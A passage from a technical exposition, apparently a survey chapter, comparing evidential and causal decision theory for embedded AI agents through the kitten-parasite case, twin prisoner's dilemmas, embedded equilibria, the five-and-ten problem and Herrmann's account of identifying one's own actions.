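| Causal agent | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

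The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone, but this doesn't make it any healthier. In Newcomb's problem it does better than the causal agent, because it takes only the closed box and usually finds the million there. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers end up with, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

Defenders of evidential decision theory answer the kitten case with what Huttegger calls the "tickle" defense. As in Skyrms's model of Newcomb's problem, the agent can learn from its own state of mind what it would otherwise learn from acting. If the parasite works only by making its host want to pet cats, an agent that has noticed this desire already has all the evidence that petting would provide. Its probability of being infected is then the same whether or not it pets the kitten, so it may as well pet it. This defense is harder to apply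 to agents like joint AIXI, whose histories contain only actions and percepts. Unless the desire shows up as a percept, the agent may have nothing to notice before it acts.

### Evidence over many steps

When an agent must make many choices, evidential decision theory can take two forms. An *action-evidential* agent updates only on its next action, while a *policy-evidential* agent updates on everything it plans to do. Everitt and colleagues show the difference by adding a doctor who can detect and remove the parasite for a fee, and whom the agent can see before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, takes this plan as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent sees the doctor, because it doesn't count a refusal as evidence until it is deciding whether to pet a kitten. Causal decision theory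 has only one form, since planned interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state.

All these agents treat their past actions as evidence. After petting the kitten, even a causal agent considers itself more likely to be infected. When it predicts the next percept, it ignores only the evidence from the action it is considering.

Evidential agents can also avoid free information. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the closed box before choosing. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes regardless. An evidential agent refuses to look. It knows that once it has seen the contents, its choice will no longer be evidence about them. It would then take both boxes, which makes it likely that the predictor has left the closed box empty.

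A causal agent has a different problem, which matters for agents that use Solomonoff's mixture. Everitt and colleagues point out that a modeler can move uncertainty from the hidden state to the environment's randomness without changing the probability of any history. This move doesn't affect an evidential agent's choices, but it may change a causal agent's. A mixture over programs has no labeled hidden state. The programs could serve as one, but different sets of hypotheses can average to the same mixture, and a causal agent might choose differently with each.

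Self-AIXI avoids part of this question because it has separate mixtures over environments and policies, so petting a kitten cannot change its beliefs about which environment it is in. But it can reason either evidentially or causally about its own later conduct, depending on whether it updates its policy weights on each action it compares. This is why it checked the map before a trip only when it made that update. The map example has the same structure as the kitten example, with carelessness in place of the parasite.

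### A prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent

Evidential reasoning looks more attractive when the hidden fact is what a similar agent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that an agent expects its opponent's move to match its own with probability $q$, whichever move it makes. The two moves are then worth

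$$V(\text{cooperate})=3q,\qquad V(\text{defect})=q+5(1-q)=5-4q,$$

so cooperating is better when $7q>5$, or when $q$ is more than $5/7$, about 0.71.

| Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The opponent therefore doesn't have to be an exact copy. A causal agent defects even against an exact copy. If it thinks its opponent will cooperate with probability $p$, it uses the same $p$ whether it cooperates or defects, so cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $1+4p$. Defecting is always better, by $1+p$.

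### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

The example assumes a value for $q$. The *embedded Bayesian agents* of Meulemans and colleagues derive it from their beliefs. Each agent has a mixture $\rho$ over universes, which it updates on its own actions as well as its percepts. The version with unlimited planning picks the policy with the highest value according to $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, which makes it action-evidential. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for this design. It allows cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and it resembles current AI prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions.

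Every universe $\lambda$ combines a policy $\pi$ for the agent with an environment $\nu$, which may contain other agents. The *degree of functional similarity* in a universe measures how much more prior weight the agent gives to the pair than it would if the two were independent:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} .$$

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and thinks the same of its opponent. It gives a weight of 0.45 to both being cooperators, 0.45 to both being defectors, and 0.05 to each mixed pair. If the two were independent, each of the four pairs would have a weight of 0.25. A matching pair therefore has a similarity of $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, about 0.85 bits, and a mixed pair has about −2.32 bits. The probability-weighted average is 0.53 bits. This is the *mutual information* between policy and environment, which measures how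 much learning one would tell the agent about the other. If the agent cooperates, it becomes 90 percent sure that its opponent will cooperate too. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

If the prior treats policies and environments as independent, the similarity is zero everywhere, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs about the two. But agents often resemble each other. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, related organisms share genes, and unrelated agents may arrive at the same solution to a problem. Solomonoff's prior also favors similarity, because a program that contains two copies of an agent only has to describe the agent once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior the mutual information is always positive. The measure registers any dependence,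 however, not only resemblance. An agent that expected its opponent to do the opposite of what it does would also have positive mutual information, and it would defect.

### Learning that the opponent is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues also describe how two identical agents could come to cooperate without knowing at first that they are identical. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to its opponent having the same policy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the opponent's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

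Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that also defects. If the opponent is a copy, only one policy has to defect $k$ times to explain $k$ rounds of mutual defection, but if it is independent, two policies have to. The probability that the opponent is a copy therefore rises to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

and with these payoffs, cooperation is better once this is more than 1/2. For $\alpha=0.2$ and some invented values of $m_k$, the first rounds look like this:

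| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

The agents cooperate from the fourth round on. Their earlier defections helped bring this about, because identical agents that break ties in the same way always make the same move, and each matching move raises the probability that the opponent is a copy. But if $m_k$ had never fallen below 0.25, they would have defected forever. The result therefore depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

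An agent doesn't need to predict itself to behave this way. Meulemans and colleagues construct a second agent that has beliefs only about environments, one of which copies its move. If that environment has enough prior weight, this agent also ends up cooperating. It falsely believes that its cooperation *causes* its opponent to cooperate, but nothing it observes contradicts this. An AIXI-like agent could therefore cooperate with its twin for the wrong reason. The embedded agent has the advantage of a correct explanation, which a simplicity prior supports to some extent in advance.

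### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other still cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues drop the assumption that the others' strategies would stay the same when one agent changes its move. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what an unexpected move would indicate. Those beliefs must also give the correct probability of everything that actually happens. An *embedded equilibrium* further requires all the agents to use the same rule for judging moves that none of them makes.

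Meulemans and colleagues study repeated games in which the players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents in these games get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth. If the agents also use the same mixture, their play approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium.

Whether cooperation is an equilibrium can depend on beliefs about moves nobody makes. Suppose an agent is almost certain of mutual cooperation and assigns the remaining probability $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection. Conditional on its own defection, it is certain that its opponent defects too, so with the original payoffs defecting is worth 1, cooperating is worth 3, and the agent cooperates. If it instead assigns $\varepsilon$ to defecting while its opponent cooperates, defecting is worth 5 and it defects. As $\varepsilon$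 shrinks to zero, both sets of beliefs approach certainty of mutual cooperation, but only the first makes cooperation an equilibrium.

Outside repeated games, an agent may also be wrong about the rewards for actions it doesn't take, and then almost any behavior can be an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, each agent might believe that any departure from its policy would bring disaster, and so never depart from it. The same result holds for agents that don't predict themselves, but an agent that reasons evidentially might also get stuck because it interprets a departure from its usual behavior as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

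### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that the twins' choices don't affect each other. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other twin defects. In Everitt and colleagues' summary of the general argument, an action under an agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action does not affect.

Meulemans and colleagues accept this for an agent that is separate from the system it models. Such an agent acts from outside and may disrupt the system's normal behavior, so its action should be represented as an intervention. But an embedded agent's decision is part of the universe it models, so nothing intervenes from outside. They argue that cutting the link between the decision and the rest of the universe discards evidence, makes predictions less accurate and leads to worse choices, such as defecting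 against a twin.

This is a good argument about prediction, but the causal theorist can accept most of it. Anyone who sees one twin cooperate should expect the other to cooperate too. The dispute is over whether that expectation should guide the twin's choice. In the kitten example, the evidential agent's conditional predictions are also accurate, since people who pet kittens really are infected more often. But by acting on them, the agent gives up a pleasure and gains nothing. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't settle which theory is right. The stronger argument for the evidential agent is that it does better against its twin, but the causal agent does better in the kitten example.

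Meulemans and colleagues also compare their agent with *functional decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Applying this theory requires working out what would happen if a deterministic program gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of this. The embedded agent avoids the problem because it is uncertain which policy it has, so some of its hypotheses predict each action it considers. But an agent that learns to predict itself gradually loses this uncertainty.

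### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant use this example to show how knowledge of one's own behavior can interfere with an easy choice. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, it assigns probability 0 to taking the ten. The expected value of taking the ten is an average over the cases in which the agent takes it, so computing it means dividing zero by zero. Under Levi's vacuity argument, the ten would no longer be an option.

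An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. It takes the five if it proves that the five pays more, and takes the ten otherwise. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
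2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this.
5. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", one can prove $P$.

The agent therefore proves $P$ and takes the five. More time to think doesn't help, because the proof is valid. The claim that taking the ten pays 0 is only vacuously true, because the agent never takes it.

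The agents built on oracles reason with probabilities instead of proofs, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. Wyeth answers the division problem by pointing out that Solomonoff's mixture with a reflective oracle never gives a finite history zero probability, because every finite history has some program that prints it, so the value of taking the ten is always defined. Everitt and colleagues require their agents to give every action a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues call a similar condition a "grain of uncertainty" and note that including one universe that behaves completely at random is enough to satisfy it.

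An agent can calculate the value of any action to which it gives positive probability, but the answer may be unreliable. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.999999 to the hypothesis that it takes the five and that both bills are genuine. It gives 0.0000002 to the hypothesis that it picks a bill at random and both are genuine, and 0.0000008 to the hypothesis that it takes the ten and the ten is counterfeit. To evaluate the ten, the agent conditions on taking it. This eliminates the main hypothesis, halves the weight of the random one, and leaves the weight of the counterfeit one unchanged. The ten is now genuine with probability 1/9 and its expected value is about 1.11, so the agent rejects it and takes the five, for the same reason that the swimmer stayed on the island.

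Repeating the choice every day does not necessarily correct the mistake. Each time the agent takes the five, the random hypothesis loses half its weight relative to the main one. But a hypothesis that predicts fives until day 100 and then a counterfeit ten loses nothing before that day, and neither does one that predicts fives and then a genuine ten. An agent that has only taken fives cannot distinguish these two from its history, so their relative weights depend on the prior. Simplicity probably favors the genuine bill, because a sudden counterfeit takes extra code to describe, but this is not guaranteed.

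The merging-of-opinions theorem doesn't help either, because it guarantees nothing about actions the agent never takes. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its hypotheses specify the reward for taking each bill, regardless of which one it actually takes. Random exploration would also solve the problem here.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* proposes another remedy, an evidential agent whose oracle answers questions about conditional probabilities. A commenter describes the oracle as always right but also a limit of black boxes that are slightly wrong. The slight errors give the agent a basis for evaluating actions it will not take. However, *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* also warns that irrational threats can sway such an agent even if the other player carries them out with probability zero. Embedded equilibria have the same difficulty, because beliefs that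 agree about everything that happens can still disagree about what would follow a move nobody makes.

### Which events are the agent's actions

Every agent discussed so far has known which events are its own actions because its designer marked them in the history. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, asks how an agent that sees itself as part of nature could identify its own actions. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory comes close to what Herrmann wants, since its agent has beliefs and desires about its own acts just as it does about anything else. But the theory takes the list of options as given and doesn't represent how the agent identifies them.

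Herrmann's answer is *desirability tracking*. Roughly, an agent regards a set of alternatives as under its control if its probabilities for them follow how desirable it finds them. If tea starts to look better than coffee, you become more confident that you will drink tea, but wanting rain more doesn't make you more confident that it will rain. You therefore regard your choice of drink, but not the weather, as under your control. The agent must be uncertain which alternative will happen, but the alternatives don't need to be open in any deeper sense. Herrmann also distinguishes complete control from weaker kinds, such as being able only to try.

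This would help the robot in the radioactive room. Its history lists both entering the room and pressing a button as actions, but it presses the right button only half the time, however much it wants to. Entering the room would therefore pass Herrmann's test, while pressing the right button would fail it. Self-reflective AIXI assumes it controls its present action and has no such test. Herrmann's agents are ideally rational, so the account does not yet explain how an agent with limited computing power could apply the test.
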